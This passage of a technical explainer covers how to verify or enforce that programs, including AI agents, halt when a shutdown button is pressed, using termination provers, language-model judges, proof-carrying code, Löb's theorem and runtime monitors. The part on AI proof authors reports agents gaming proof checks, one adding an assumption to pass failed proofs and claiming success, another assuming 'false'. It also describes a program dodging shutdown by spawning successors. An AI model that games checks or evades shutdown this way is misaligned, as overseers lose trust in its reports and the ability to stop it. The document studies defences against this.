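The press may come during a task step, so the loops inside task steps also need ranking functions. The variant that runs a Goldbach search fails here. If the conjecture is true, the search never ends and has no ranking function. If it is false, a ranking function exists, but an analyser could prove this only by establishing that a counterexample exists.

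### The Linux kernel's verifier

A sound-by-design analyser of this kind runs on a very large number of computers. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, lets users load small programs written in a language called eBPF, for example to filter network traffic. These programs run inside the kernel, where an endless loop could freeze a processor and a stray memory write could compromise the machine, so a verifier checks each program before it runs. Pérez-Acle classifies the programs the verifier accepts as a decidable set between O and P that leaves out some safe programs.

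The verifier follows the paths through the program one instruction at a time, and records the range of possible values for each register and which of its bits are known. It skips a path if an already verified state covers the current one. Until 2019 it rejected every loop. Since then it has accepted a loop if it can follow every iteration until the loop ends, without searching for a ranking function. It reports an infinite loop if a state repeats.

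The verifier stops after examining one million instructions, counting repeats. A five-instruction loop can therefore run about 200,000 times. The verifier rejects one that runs 300,000 times, even though it would finish in a couple of milliseconds on a fast processor. Programs with many branches can also exceed the limit, since 20 independent yes-or-no tests can produce more than a million paths if the verifier can't merge any. It would also reject the pointless test of `n + free`, because it mostly tracks registers separately.

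The eBPF verifier would always reject the button program's outer loop. eBPF programs don't need such a loop, because the kernel calls them again for each event, such as the arrival of a network packet. An eBPF program is like the `step` function of the last section, and the kernel supplies the loop.

For longer loops, Linux has since 2022 offered a helper function that repeats a piece of code up to 2²³ (about 8.4 million) times. The helper enforces the limit, so the verifier doesn't have to follow each repetition. Programs can nest these calls. Two levels allow 2⁴⁶ repetitions, which take almost 20 hours at a billion per second, and three levels take about 19,000 years. Such a program has eventual shutdown, but its deadline is too long to be useful.

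The verifier has also approved unsafe programs, because of bugs in its own code:

- In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul used a mistake in how it computed ranges after 32-bit comparisons to take over a Linux machine at a hacking contest. The verifier had recorded a narrower range than the register could really have.
- In 2023 Google researchers reported that it sometimes skipped a path as already covered when it wasn't, which let a program read and write any kernel memory.
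- Until late 2023 it examined code passed to the repeating helper as if that code ran only once, and so missed errors that appear from the second repetition on.

Each of these breaks the one rule of abstract interpretation, that the description must cover every state the program can reach. A program that can write to kernel memory can also disable whatever was meant to stop it. The verifier has more than 20,000 lines of C, all of them in the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold.

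### How well termination provers do

Research tools attempt much harder programs. The yearly Competition on Software Verification compares them, and Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, report on 36,402 tasks with C programs, covering six properties, one of which is termination. Each tool gets 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. The scoring for termination is:

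| Verdict | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Terminates" | +2 | −32 |
| "Doesn't terminate" | +1 | −16 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |

Guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the tool is right more than 16 times out of 17, or about 94% of the time. That threshold is strict for a competition, but it doesn't require soundness. A tool that wrongly approved one program in 50 would still score well, but a gatekeeper could not accept that error rate for shutdown.

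In SV-COMP's 2026 termination ranking, PROTON came first, UAutomizer second and AProVE third. The competition let tools support a verdict of "terminates" with a proof in a new format, but didn't require one. Validators examined the proofs that were supplied, and the results didn't affect the score. SV-COMP makes this validation mandatory from 2027. A tool that reported non-termination already had to supply a witness, which describes an endless run that a separate program can confirm.

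The best recent results on finding ranking functions come from combining a language model with a conventional prover. RAINFALL, which Li and colleagues presented in October 2026, gives the model a C program with four gaps around its loop. The model fills them with variables that store the value of a ranking function before and after each pass, and with assertions that the value falls, that it stays at or above 0 while the loop runs, and that the loop stops if the value drops below 0. RAINFALL then checks that the original code is unchanged and the assertions are complete, and UAutomizer tries to prove that the assertions always hold. If a check or the proof fails, the model gets the reason and tries again, up to five times.

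The loop with *x* and *y* shows why all these checks are necessary. In one attempt, the model produced *x* as the ranking function but changed `x = x - y` to `x = x - 1`, so its answer was valid for a different program. In another, it produced (−*y*, *x* − 2), which UAutomizer showed to fail when *x* and *y* both start at 1, because both functions are already negative. Given that counterexample, the model produced (−*y*, *x*), which UAutomizer proved correct.

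Li and colleagues tested RAINFALL on 358 C programs that all terminate, using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| Tool | Programs proved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AProVE | 282 | 78.77% |
| UAutomizer | 283 | 79.05% |
| PROTON 2.1 | 311 | 86.87% |
| RAINFALL | 333 | 93.02% |
| RAINFALL and PROTON 2.1 together | 346 | 96.65% |

On the first attempt, RAINFALL proved that 302 of the programs terminate. Some of its ranking functions were quite simple. Four conventional tools failed on one program because they ran out of time or memory, or found no candidate. For that program, the model found *N* − *x* + 4 − 4*z*, a linear function that a template could have expressed.

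The test covers only programs with a single loop, and some of the 358 are duplicates because they appear in both source collections. The programs are public, so they may have been in the model's training data. None of this affects soundness, because RAINFALL approves only what UAutomizer proves, however often the model's proposals are wrong. This assumes that UAutomizer and the other checks are correct and that overflow doesn't occur.

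### Language models as judges

A language model can also give the verdict itself. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave several models the 2,328 termination tasks of the 2025 competition in a study published in January 2026. Two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had F1 scores between 0.96 and 0.98. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both with missed cases and with false alarms.)

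Sultan and colleagues also took ten answers per program and changed the verdict to "unknown" unless all ten agreed. Under the competition's scoring, only PROTON then did better than these two models. The older GPT-4o rose from −5,145 points to 546, which shows how much a weak model can gain by abstaining. But ten answers from the same model can share the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove the verdict correct.

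The models had much more trouble justifying their verdicts. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that a program doesn't terminate, only about 41% of their witnesses passed UAutomizer's check. Each witness had to be a graph of program states with a cycle in it, but this awkward format explains only part of the problem. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a valid graph 80% of the time and a correct formula for the inputs that cause an endless run 87% of the time. Scores also fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's mistakes were concentrated in multithreaded programs.

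Newer results, from May 2026, separate the two kinds of error. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 50 terminating and 50 non-terminating programs, among other tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for four of the models, with results for programs of 101 to 400 lines in brackets.

| Model | Terminating programs | Non-terminating programs |
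|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.5 (100) | 89.0 (70.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0 (91.7) | 85.0 (75.0) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 76.5 (58.3) | 100 (100) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 (100) | 47.5 (5.0) |

For a gatekeeper, the right-hand column matters far more, because errors there can let through a program that never halts. By that standard GPT-OSS 120B, a smaller open model, is the best of the four, though it fails on many programs that do halt. Mistral Large 3 is perfect on the halting programs, but it missed more than half of the non-terminating ones and 95% of the longer non-terminating ones. One program it got wrong repeatedly subtracts 2 from an unsigned number until the number is 0. If the number starts odd, it wraps from 1 to the largest value that fits, which is also odd, so it never reaches 0. The model's output mentioned this jump, but its final answer was still that the program must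 stop.

These figures are rough, because there were only about ten longer non-terminating programs, the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and Bayer and colleagues counted a missing answer as an error. All the models are also older than the best ones available in December 2026, which probably make fewer mistakes. But a lower error rate would not turn such a verdict into a certificate. A model that only proposes ranking functions is more useful to a gatekeeper, who can check them, than a better model whose verdict has to be taken on trust.

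### What every sound analyser leaves out

However good an analyser becomes, there is a program that obeys its button and that the analyser never approves. Suppose that every approval comes with a certificate, finite evidence that a terminating procedure can check. (For an analyser that simply runs until it approves, the number of steps it took can serve as the certificate.) Number all possible certificates 1, 2, 3 and so on, and consider this program, which contains the checking procedure and can obtain its own text:

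```
Q:  n = 0
    repeat forever:
        if pressed():
            check certificates 1 to n for the claim "Q shuts down"
            if one of them is valid: loop forever
            halt
        do_task_step()
        n = n + 1
```

If certificate number *c* were valid, Q would loop forever after any press it detects in round *c* or later. The analyser would then have approved a program that does not always halt when its button is pressed, which a sound analyser never does. So no valid certificate exists. Each search checks finitely many certificates and finds no valid one, so Q halts after every press if its task steps are short.

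Q is longer than the checking procedure by a fixed amount. Pérez-Acle, who proved this result, took the rule "never perform the forbidden operation" and built a similar program against each of four simple certifiers, which were 64 to 409 characters long. The fixed part added 938 to 949 characters. No certifier approved the program written against it, and none of the programs performed the operation in 100,000 steps.

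One can repair the analyser by adding Q to its list of approved programs. The repaired analyser is still sound, but it has a new checking procedure and therefore a new Q. Any such analyser fails to approve infinitely many programs with eventual shutdown. If it missed only finitely many, one could add them all, and the programs with eventual shutdown would form a confirmable set, which they don't.

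This has little practical effect. Nobody writes Q by accident, and for a tool as large as UAutomizer, Q would be an enormous program. Refusing to certify it also does no harm to safety. The refusals that matter involve ordinary programs whose ranking functions are hard to find, and these refusals are becoming rarer as tools improve.

Q is also odd because we have just proved that it obeys its button. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, build a theorem on this. They consider an AI system that may abstain. It is accurate if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is accurate, and human-level if it has a nonzero chance of solving any problem that a human can provably solve. They prove that no system can be all three.

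For termination, their proof uses a program D that takes another program P and a record of the system's run on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always halts, D runs P on the same two inputs and puts the word "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise, D returns 0. If the system is accurate, D always halts, because it runs P only when P halts. But if the system approved D, then D would call itself forever when given its own text and the record of that approval, so the approval would be false. An accurate system therefore never approves D. Because D only inspects a finished record of the system's run, the proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes fail to answer.

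People who trust the system can follow this argument and conclude that the program always halts, which the system itself can never report. They can do so because they assume the system is accurate. A second AI system that made the same assumption could approve the program just as easily, and someone could then write another program that the second system couldn't approve. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the older argument by John Lucas and Roger Penrose that human minds surpass machines, and note the standard objection that humans can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. Their definition of human-level is also demanding, since a system fails it by missing a single program.

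Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar limit for systems that give calibrated probabilities instead of verdicts. A system is calibrated if a program it rates as halting with probability *p* does halt with a probability close to *p*.

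## How can a program carry its own proof of shutdown?

An analyser that answers "unknown" may have missed an argument that the program's author knows. The author can write that argument as a formal proof and send it with the program, so whoever wants to run the program only has to check the proof. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, called this proof-carrying code. The author, who may be an AI system, can spend months on the proof and use any tools, and nobody has to trust the author or the tools.

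### From policy to proof

Necula and Lee wanted to let users run their own machine code inside the kernel of an operating system, where a stray memory access can bring down the whole machine. Their method has four steps:

1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy. It consists of a precondition (facts that hold whenever the kernel calls the program), some logical axioms, and a generator, which is a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
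2. The author runs the generator on the program.
3. The author proves the resulting formula from the axioms and attaches the proof to the program.
4. The kernel runs the generator again, on the code it has received, and checks that the attached proof proves that formula. If so, it runs the code with no further checks.

The generator works backwards from the end of the program. Write VCᵢ for the condition under which the program can safely continue from instruction *i*. If instruction *i* copies the memory word at address *a* into register *r*, then

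$$VC_i = \text{readable}(a) \;\wedge\; VC_{i+1}[\,r \leftarrow \text{word at } a\,],$$

where the square brackets mean that the word at *a* replaces *r* in the formula. If instruction *i* jumps to instruction *j* when *r* is 0, then

$$VC_i = (r = 0 \Rightarrow VC_j) \;\wedge\; (r \ne 0 \Rightarrow VC_{i+1}).$$

In their first example, the kernel keeps a table with a tag and a data word for each user. Users may read both, but may change the data word only if the tag is not 0. A seven-instruction program adds 1 to the data word and skips the write if the tag is 0. The formula for this program simplifies to two claims, that both words are readable and that the data word is writable if the tag is not 0. These follow directly from the precondition, and checking the proof took 1.4 milliseconds. Without the instruction that skips the write, the formula would require the data word to be writable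 even when the tag is 0, which could not be proved.

An attacker can't use tampering to get a program that violates the policy past the check. A changed program usually produces a different formula, so the old proof fails. If someone changes both the program and the proof and the check still succeeds, the new program also obeys the policy.

Checking a given proof is decidable. A proof is a finite list of steps, each of which must follow from the axioms and earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules, so a checker can check each step in turn and stop at the end. Finding a proof is much harder, because no algorithm can determine for every formula whether it has one. A search through all possible proofs, shortest first, will find a proof if there is one but will otherwise run forever. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* attributes the method's practical advantages to this difference. The program's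 author finds the proof once, in advance, and the host only has to check it.

### Four packet filters

The main experiment used packet filters, small programs that select which incoming network packets to pass to an application. Necula and Lee wrote four of them by hand in assembly language and tested them on a 175 MHz workstation.

| Packets accepted | Instructions | Size with proof | Time to check |
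|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The checker was about five pages of C. Producing a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it, and the theorem prover sometimes needed a person to supply a fact about arithmetic.

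The filters ran about ten times faster than filters for eBPF's predecessor, the BSD Packet Filter, which interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses while it ran. After 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on the measured network, the TCP filter had saved as much time as it took to check its proof. These results are good, but the filters were tiny programs without loops.

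### A safe program may run forever

Necula and Lee's safety theorem doesn't guarantee that a program halts. It states that if the proof is valid and the precondition holds at the start, then in every state the program reaches, either it is at its return instruction and the policy's final condition holds, or it can take another permitted step. A program that takes permitted steps forever satisfies this. Necula's 1997 version guarantees the final condition only "if it terminates".

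The packet filters halted only because their policy included a separate rule that every jump must go forward. Under that rule no instruction can run twice, so a 47-instruction filter halts within 47 steps. The button program can't follow the rule, because both of its loops jump back.

Necula and Lee also certified one program with a loop, a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum. The program's author supplies an invariant for each loop, and Necula and Lee wrote this one by hand. The generator treats the loop body as a separate program that must start and end with the invariant true. The routine and its proof together took up 1,610 bytes, and the proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check.

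However, an invariant doesn't show that a loop ends. A program whose only instruction jumps to itself never halts, but if its invariant is "true", the generator requires only a one-line proof that "true" implies "true".

Necula and Lee left guarantees about resource use for future work, although they thought their framework could already express them.

### Proof obligations for the button program

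To guarantee that loops end, the generator has to demand a ranking function for each loop as well as an invariant. Suppose a loop has invariant *I* and test *b*, and a pass leads from state *s* to state *s′*. The author supplies a function *f* with whole-number values and proves

$$I(s) \wedge b(s) \;\Rightarrow\; I(s') \,\wedge\, f(s) \ge 0 \,\wedge\, f(s') < f(s).$$

The checker needs only the proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person, a solver or a language model found *f*.

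The outer loop of the button program needs an exemption, since it should run forever if nobody presses the button. The programmer can instead give an upper limit, Φ, on the number of machine steps left after a press. As before, assume that a task step takes at most 1,000 machine steps, closing a file takes 20, and at most 100 files are open. The button test and the halt together take 10 machine steps, say 8 for the test and 2 for the halt. Let *n* be the number of open files and *r* the number of machine steps the current task step can still take.

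| Where the program is after the press | Φ |
|---|---|
| In a task step | *r* + 2,000 + 10 |
| At the button test | 20*n* + 10 |
| At the start of a clean-up pass | 20*n* + 2 |
| Halted | 0 |

Φ has to fall by at least the number of steps the program takes from one row to the next. Closing a file, for example, takes 20 steps and lowers 20*n* by 20. Φ is largest when the press comes at the start of a task step, where it equals 1,000 + 2,000 + 10 = 3,010, the deadline worked out earlier. To make this a proof, the author has to establish four facts:

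- **File limit:** at most 100 files are open at the start, and no task step ends with more than 100 open.
- **Task steps:** every task step returns within 1,000 machine steps, which requires a limit on every loop inside it.
- **Clean-up:** a pass that starts with *n* > 0 files open takes at most 20 steps and ends with *n* − 1 open.
- **Button:** once `pressed()` returns true it keeps returning true, and no instruction overwrites it or the rest of the loop.

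Each faulty button program fails on one of these. The Goldbach search breaks the limit on task steps whether or not the conjecture is true, because any counterexample lies far more than 1,000 steps away. If each clean-up pass opens a log file, the pass ends with *n* files open instead of *n* − 1. The careless software update overwrites `pressed()`.

If the number of files has no cap, the author can still prove eventual shutdown. Suppose each task step opens at most five files. If a step starts with *n* files open, Φ during that step is *r* + 20(*n* + 5) + 10. Φ still falls to 0 after every press, but its starting value depends on *n*, so no single deadline covers every press.

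Proving that a program obeys the rule against outside action after the press doesn't require a ranking function. At each instruction that sends a message, the generator only has to require a proof that nobody has pressed the button yet. The author can prove this only if the machine tests the button and sends the message as one operation.

If a loop has no known ranking function, the programmer can add a step budget. Necula and Lee point out that programmers may insert extra run-time checks to make a proof easier, and a countdown like Turner's is a ranking function whatever else the loop does.

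In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) use the same technique in a proof checker for the Linux kernel. The checker sets counters for time and memory in proportion to the size of its input and lowers them before each loop pass or memory allocation that depends on the input. They prove that the checker therefore halts in linear time, even when an attacker has written a proof to keep it running.

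### Certified running times

Several later systems certify resource use directly. Carbonneaux and colleagues presented a system in 2014 that derives verified limits on the stack memory of compiled C programs, according to *Execution Time Program Verification With Tight Bounds* (2022). The 2022 paper provides a logic for proving limits on running time, and the user can help make these limits as tight as possible.

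The certificates in *CrossCheck I* (Dall'Olio, 2026) come close to what the button program needs. Each certificate contains the program's text, an invariant and a ranking function for each loop, and numbers called Farkas multipliers, which let a checker confirm inequalities by simple arithmetic. For example, the table of Φ relies on 20*n* + 10 being at most 2,010, which follows from *n* ≤ 100 if we multiply both sides by 20 and add 10. The certificate supplies the multiplier 20, and the checker does the multiplication. Dall'Olio proved in Lean that if the checker accepts a certificate, the certificate's limit holds for every execution of the program.

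An author can certify a limit of 1,000 steps for the button program's task step and 2,000 for its clean-up, then add the rest as above. The author can't certify a total running time for the program, because it runs forever if nobody presses the button.

On a real machine, other events can interrupt the clean-up. Dall'Olio's checker can also verify response-time limits that account for interrupts. Suppose the network card interrupts the program at most once every 1,000 steps, and handling each interrupt takes 100 steps. Any stretch of 3,410 steps contains at most four interrupts, which use 400 steps and leave 3,010 for the button program, so the deadline rises to 3,410.

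These limits count abstract steps, with a weight for each instruction. Converting them to seconds requires a model of the processor's caches and pipelines, which *CrossCheck I* doesn't include. It also reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how often the method succeeds on ordinary code.

### Compliant programs without a proof

The set of programs that have a proof of eventual shutdown is confirmable, but the set of all programs with eventual shutdown is not. A fixed sound proof system, like any other sound analyser, therefore has no proof for infinitely many programs that do have eventual shutdown.

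The earlier program Q, which searches for certificates about itself, is one example, but others don't involve proofs at all. One takes a whole number and writes it as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents also written this way. It replaces every 2 by 3 and subtracts 1. Then it writes the result in powers of 3, replaces every 3 by 4, subtracts 1, and so on, stopping if it reaches 0. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is too weak to prove this.

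A button program that responds to a press in round *n* by following the sequence from *n* to 0 and then halting has eventual shutdown. If the host's policy contains only the axioms of Peano arithmetic, no valid proof exists for this program, but one does if the policy also contains the axioms of set theory. A host can therefore admit more programs by adopting stronger axioms, but it then has to trust those axioms.

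Excluding this program matters little, because the sequence starting from 4 takes a number of steps with more than 120 million digits. More often, a proof exists but the author can't find it. The author can then change the program, for example by adding a step limit, until the proof is easy.

### What the host still has to trust

A host that accepts a proof must trust the checker, the generator, the axioms, the policy and the hardware, but not the program's author. In proof-carrying code, the host doesn't have to trust the compiler either, because the proof is about the machine code that will run. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) notes that a compiler that outputs a proof with each program doesn't need to be verified, since the host checks every proof.

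Appel and Felty (2000), in *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code*, set out to make the trusted base smaller. They observe that only bugs on the host's side, not the program author's, can compromise safety. Necula's system had trusted rules about data, such as "if an address holds a pair of values, then that address and the next one are readable". An error in such a rule could let unsafe programs pass. Appel and Felty instead define a pair in terms of the contents of memory and prove the rule as a theorem. They also describe what each machine instruction does using definitions in the logic instead of code in the generator. This approach, known as foundational proof-carrying code, reduces what must be trusted but makes proofs longer.

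Their model also allows programs to overwrite their own instructions, so even in a two-instruction example, the proof has to include the fact that both instructions are still in memory. A proof about the button program likewise has to include the fact that the button test is still in memory, to rule out the software update that overwrites it.

Current work on Linux shows that an error in the checker is a real danger. The eBPF verifier rejects some safe programs because it tracks each register separately. Cai and colleagues give the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer, where the second record is no larger than the space left by the first. Two research projects, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) and Proof-Carrying BPF, let the user supply a proof in such cases. The proof for Cai's example has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

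Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker, about 5,000 lines of C. For some kinds of proof step, the checker accepted the conclusion without checking it. They showed that an attacker could use the bugs to forge proofs and get unsafe programs into the kernel. They also proved in Lean that their replacement, Keel, accepts only valid proofs. In a test on 1,891 certificates, Keel accepted every one that the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that the old checker rejected. Inside the kernel, Keel was 1.3 times as fast as the old checker overall.

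Even Keel requires us to trust a good deal, including the part of the eBPF verifier that constructs the formula, the definitions of machine arithmetic and of the C language, the program that prints Keel as C code, and the C compiler. These proofs mostly concern conditions such as memory limits, and the verifier itself still has to establish that the program ends.

A correct proof of the wrong statement is also dangerous. Suppose the policy represents the button as an ordinary variable and requires the program to halt if this variable stays true. A program that sets the variable back to false after every press satisfies the policy and never halts. If the precondition accidentally contains a contradiction, such as *n* being both 0 and positive, every formula follows from it, so every program passes.

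A proof checker can't detect such mistakes. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents write verified checkers, and stresses that protecting a specification from later changes doesn't make it correct. Reviewers in the project look for cases that a specification wrongly allows, and these become tests that the checker must reject. The faulty button programs could serve as such tests for a shutdown policy.

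In one of his examples, an early proof covered how a checker reached its verdict but not how it reported it. When a test swapped the instructions for reporting acceptance and rejection, the altered checker still passed verification and printed "verified" for every proof it rejected.

### AI systems as authors of proofs

Necula and Lee considered the difficulty of generating proofs automatically one of the most serious obstacles to practical use. In 2026, AI systems made generating proofs much easier.

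*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 proved the correctness of one pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for the language of the Rocq proof assistant. The model used as a template the proof for a closely related pass, which had taken human experts several months. Its own proof was about 7,800 lines long and took roughly 96 hours. Paraskevopoulou guided the model in ordinary language but wrote none of the proof.

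The theorem covers only source programs that halt. This would be enough for task steps and clean-up code, which always return, but not for an agent's outer loop, which runs until someone stops it. The model's counterexample proves that, for programs that run forever, the method used for the earlier pass doesn't carry over to this one.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, a library of theorems for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. The model had up to 30 attempts at each lemma and no expert help. A single Iris lemma can take an expert hours or days to prove. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted, and those theorems were mostly easier.

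The human proofs of these lemmas were public and may have been in the model's training data. Kan and colleagues also had the model prove 72 lemmas that nobody had yet translated into the unfinished Lean version of Iris. That is somewhat better evidence, though proofs of the original lemmas were public too. In both cases experts had already stated exactly what to prove, whereas someone writing a new button program also has to find the invariants and ranking functions.

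Verification of existing software has also grown quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. Taken literally, this includes halting. But each test program handles one input and finishes, so it resembles one step of an agent's task more than a whole agent.

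An AI system with an incentive to get its proofs accepted may also look for ways around the check. Proof assistants have commands that accept a statement without proof, which are useful while a proof is unfinished. Philipp cites a coding agent that made failed proofs pass by adding an assumption and then reported success, and a model that learned to assume "false", from which any statement can be proved. To guard against this, Kan and colleagues blocked any edit that used such a command and checked that the model hadn't dropped or changed the lemma it was supposed to prove.

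More complicated tools offer more to exploit. Many program verifiers translate a program into formulas and accept a large automatic solver's answer. Philipp's project found errors in five solvers and three proof checkers. He therefore requires solvers to supply a proof with each answer, and most kinds of proof have two verified checkers, written by separate AI agents. The agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a person reviewed the specifications. The checkers have certified all 3,726 solver answers used to verify 20 code packages, which include the checkers themselves.

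Philipp also tested this arrangement by planting defects. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools meant to keep the agents from altering specifications or hiding assumptions let attacks through in six places, which he has since fixed. The result suggests that when an AI system writes both a program and its proof, the unverified software around the checker deserves as much attention as the checker.

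### Programs that start other programs

A program can obey its own button and still leave something running. Suppose it starts a second program during a task step and later halts correctly when someone presses the button. Nothing in the proof so far stops the second program from carrying on. Necula mentioned code that generates code only briefly, as a subject for more expressive logics, but for an AI system that writes successors it is a central case. The policy has to include rules about new code:

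- The program obeys its button.
- It runs new code only after the checker has accepted a proof that the new code obeys this same policy.
- Every program it starts responds to the same button, and it starts nothing after the press.

If the checker is sound and the first program obeys the policy, every later program does too. The first program starts only programs with valid proofs, those programs do the same, and so on.

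Without the ban on starting programs after the press, a program could respond to the press by starting a successor and halting, and the successor could do the same. Each program would halt promptly, but one would always be running.

Checking a proof also takes time, which counts towards the deadline. If the checker needs at most 50 steps per byte, a 1,024-byte proof takes up to 51,200 steps, far more than the 1,000 allowed for a task step. The program can either have a later deadline or split the check into pieces of at most 1,000 steps and test the button between them. Either way, the checker needs its own proven time limit, as Keel has.

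The policy should also limit how many programs run at once. If 100 button programs share one processor and each needs 3,010 steps to halt, the last one may not halt until 301,000 steps after the press.

A program can't, in general, prove in advance that everything it will ever approve obeys the button. This follows from Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a sound proof system that includes basic arithmetic. By the theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ. Now consider an agent that reasons in T and approves any successor that comes with a T-proof of "this program obeys its button". To justify this rule in advance, the agent would have to prove in T, for every program *q*, that if T proves *q* obeys its button, then *q* does obey it. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every *q* obeys its button, including programs that don't. A sound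 system can't prove false statements, so the agent can't prove in T that everything T proves is true, even though T is sound.

Checking each proof avoids most of this difficulty. When a successor arrives with a proof in T, the agent can use that proof to conclude in T that the successor obeys its button, without assuming anything general about T. The agent can also prove that it runs only code that the checker has accepted, because this is a fact about its own instructions. But it can't use this to prove in T that every future program in the chain will obey the button. The people who run the first program can reach that conclusion because they assume that T is sound, and this assumption is part of the trusted base. They could prove that T is sound in a stronger system, but would then have to trust that system instead.

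## Why not add the button check instead of verifying it?

There seems to be a much easier solution than proving that a program P obeys its button. Someone can run P inside a second program that tests the button itself:

```
W(P):  repeat until P halts:
           if pressed(): halt
           execute the next instruction of P
```

W is an interpreter with one extra line, which tests the button between P's instructions and halts if it has been pressed. Suppose W takes at most 50 machine steps to execute an instruction of P, 8 to test the button and 2 to halt. Then W(P) halts within 60 steps of any press, whatever P is. W can stop a Goldbach search partway through, or a clean-up loop that would otherwise never end. A careless software update can overwrite P's copy of `pressed()` but not W's, as long as P can't write to W's memory. The only condition on P's instructions is that each finishes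 quickly, so none can wait for a reply from a remote server.

This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because W changes the program instead of classifying it. The earlier program B obeys its button exactly when M never halts, but W(B) obeys it for every M, because W stops B at the next instruction. Every program of the form W(P) has eventual shutdown, so the property is trivial for these programs, and a gatekeeper can recognise them by checking for the text of W. It is still as hard to determine whether B would have halted by itself, but the person at the button no longer needs to know. Pérez-Acle makes the same distinction between monitoring a program's execution and classifying the unmodified program.

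### Interrupts, inserted tests and watchdog timers

Testing the button before every instruction is slow. In the example, W spends up to 58 steps on each instruction of P. An operating system can do the same job with less slowdown by using a hardware timer that interrupts the processor, say, every millisecond. The processor then switches to the operating system's code, whatever the program was doing. At a billion steps per second, this happens once every million steps. If the operating system needs 1,000 steps to test the button and end the program, the slowdown is about 0.1%, and the program halts within about a millisecond of the press.

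A tool can also insert button tests into the program before it runs. It needs them only where the program jumps backwards, since a program that only moves forwards soon reaches its last instruction. With tests there, a program of 50,000 instructions executes at most 50,000 between tests. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) described two prototypes that inserted security checks into Intel machine code and Java programs. They analysed each program to simplify the inserted code.

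A watchdog timer is a counter, usually in separate hardware, that stops or restarts the machine unless the program keeps resetting it. If the button program resets the timer at the start of each button test, the longest normal gap is the 2,010 steps from a successful test to the halt, so an engineer can set the timer to slightly more than that. The Goldbach search and the endless clean-up both run longer than this without a reset, so the timer stops them. A watchdog only detects hangs, so it misses the variant with the overwritten button test, which ignores the button but keeps resetting the timer.

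Industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves, have a similar limit. They repeatedly read their sensors, compute a response and send commands. If a cycle takes too long, the controller stops and reports an error, according to *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021).

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider also proved that any such supervisor can enforce only safety properties. His execution monitor observes a program's steps and stops the program if the next step would break a rule. It has no information about what the program would do later. It must reject a bad run after finitely many steps, and it can't allow a violation that later steps might correct, because the program might stop first.

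One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. If we replace reading a file with pressing the button, we get a monitor for "no outside action after the press". It needs only two states. Before the press it permits everything, and afterwards it forbids only sending. Whoever writes the rule must make "sending" cover every way the program can act on the outside world, and Schneider warns that some of these may be hard to find.

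Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives almost the same rule for AI agents that use tools: "after the user revokes access, send nothing further". Ray's gate blocks a forbidden action and lets the agent continue. Rules like this are easier to enforce than one against emailing personal information, which relies on an error-prone classifier to judge each message.

A monitor can enforce a deadline by counting steps from the press and stopping the program at the limit. It can't enforce eventual shutdown exactly, because eventual shutdown is a liveness property and there is never a step at which the monitor has to act. W guarantees eventual shutdown only by enforcing a stricter rule, a deadline of 60 steps. As Schneider notes, a monitor for a stricter rule also enforces the weaker one, but it may stop runs that the weaker rule allows. W stops every run in which the program would have closed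 its files properly but needed more than 60 steps.

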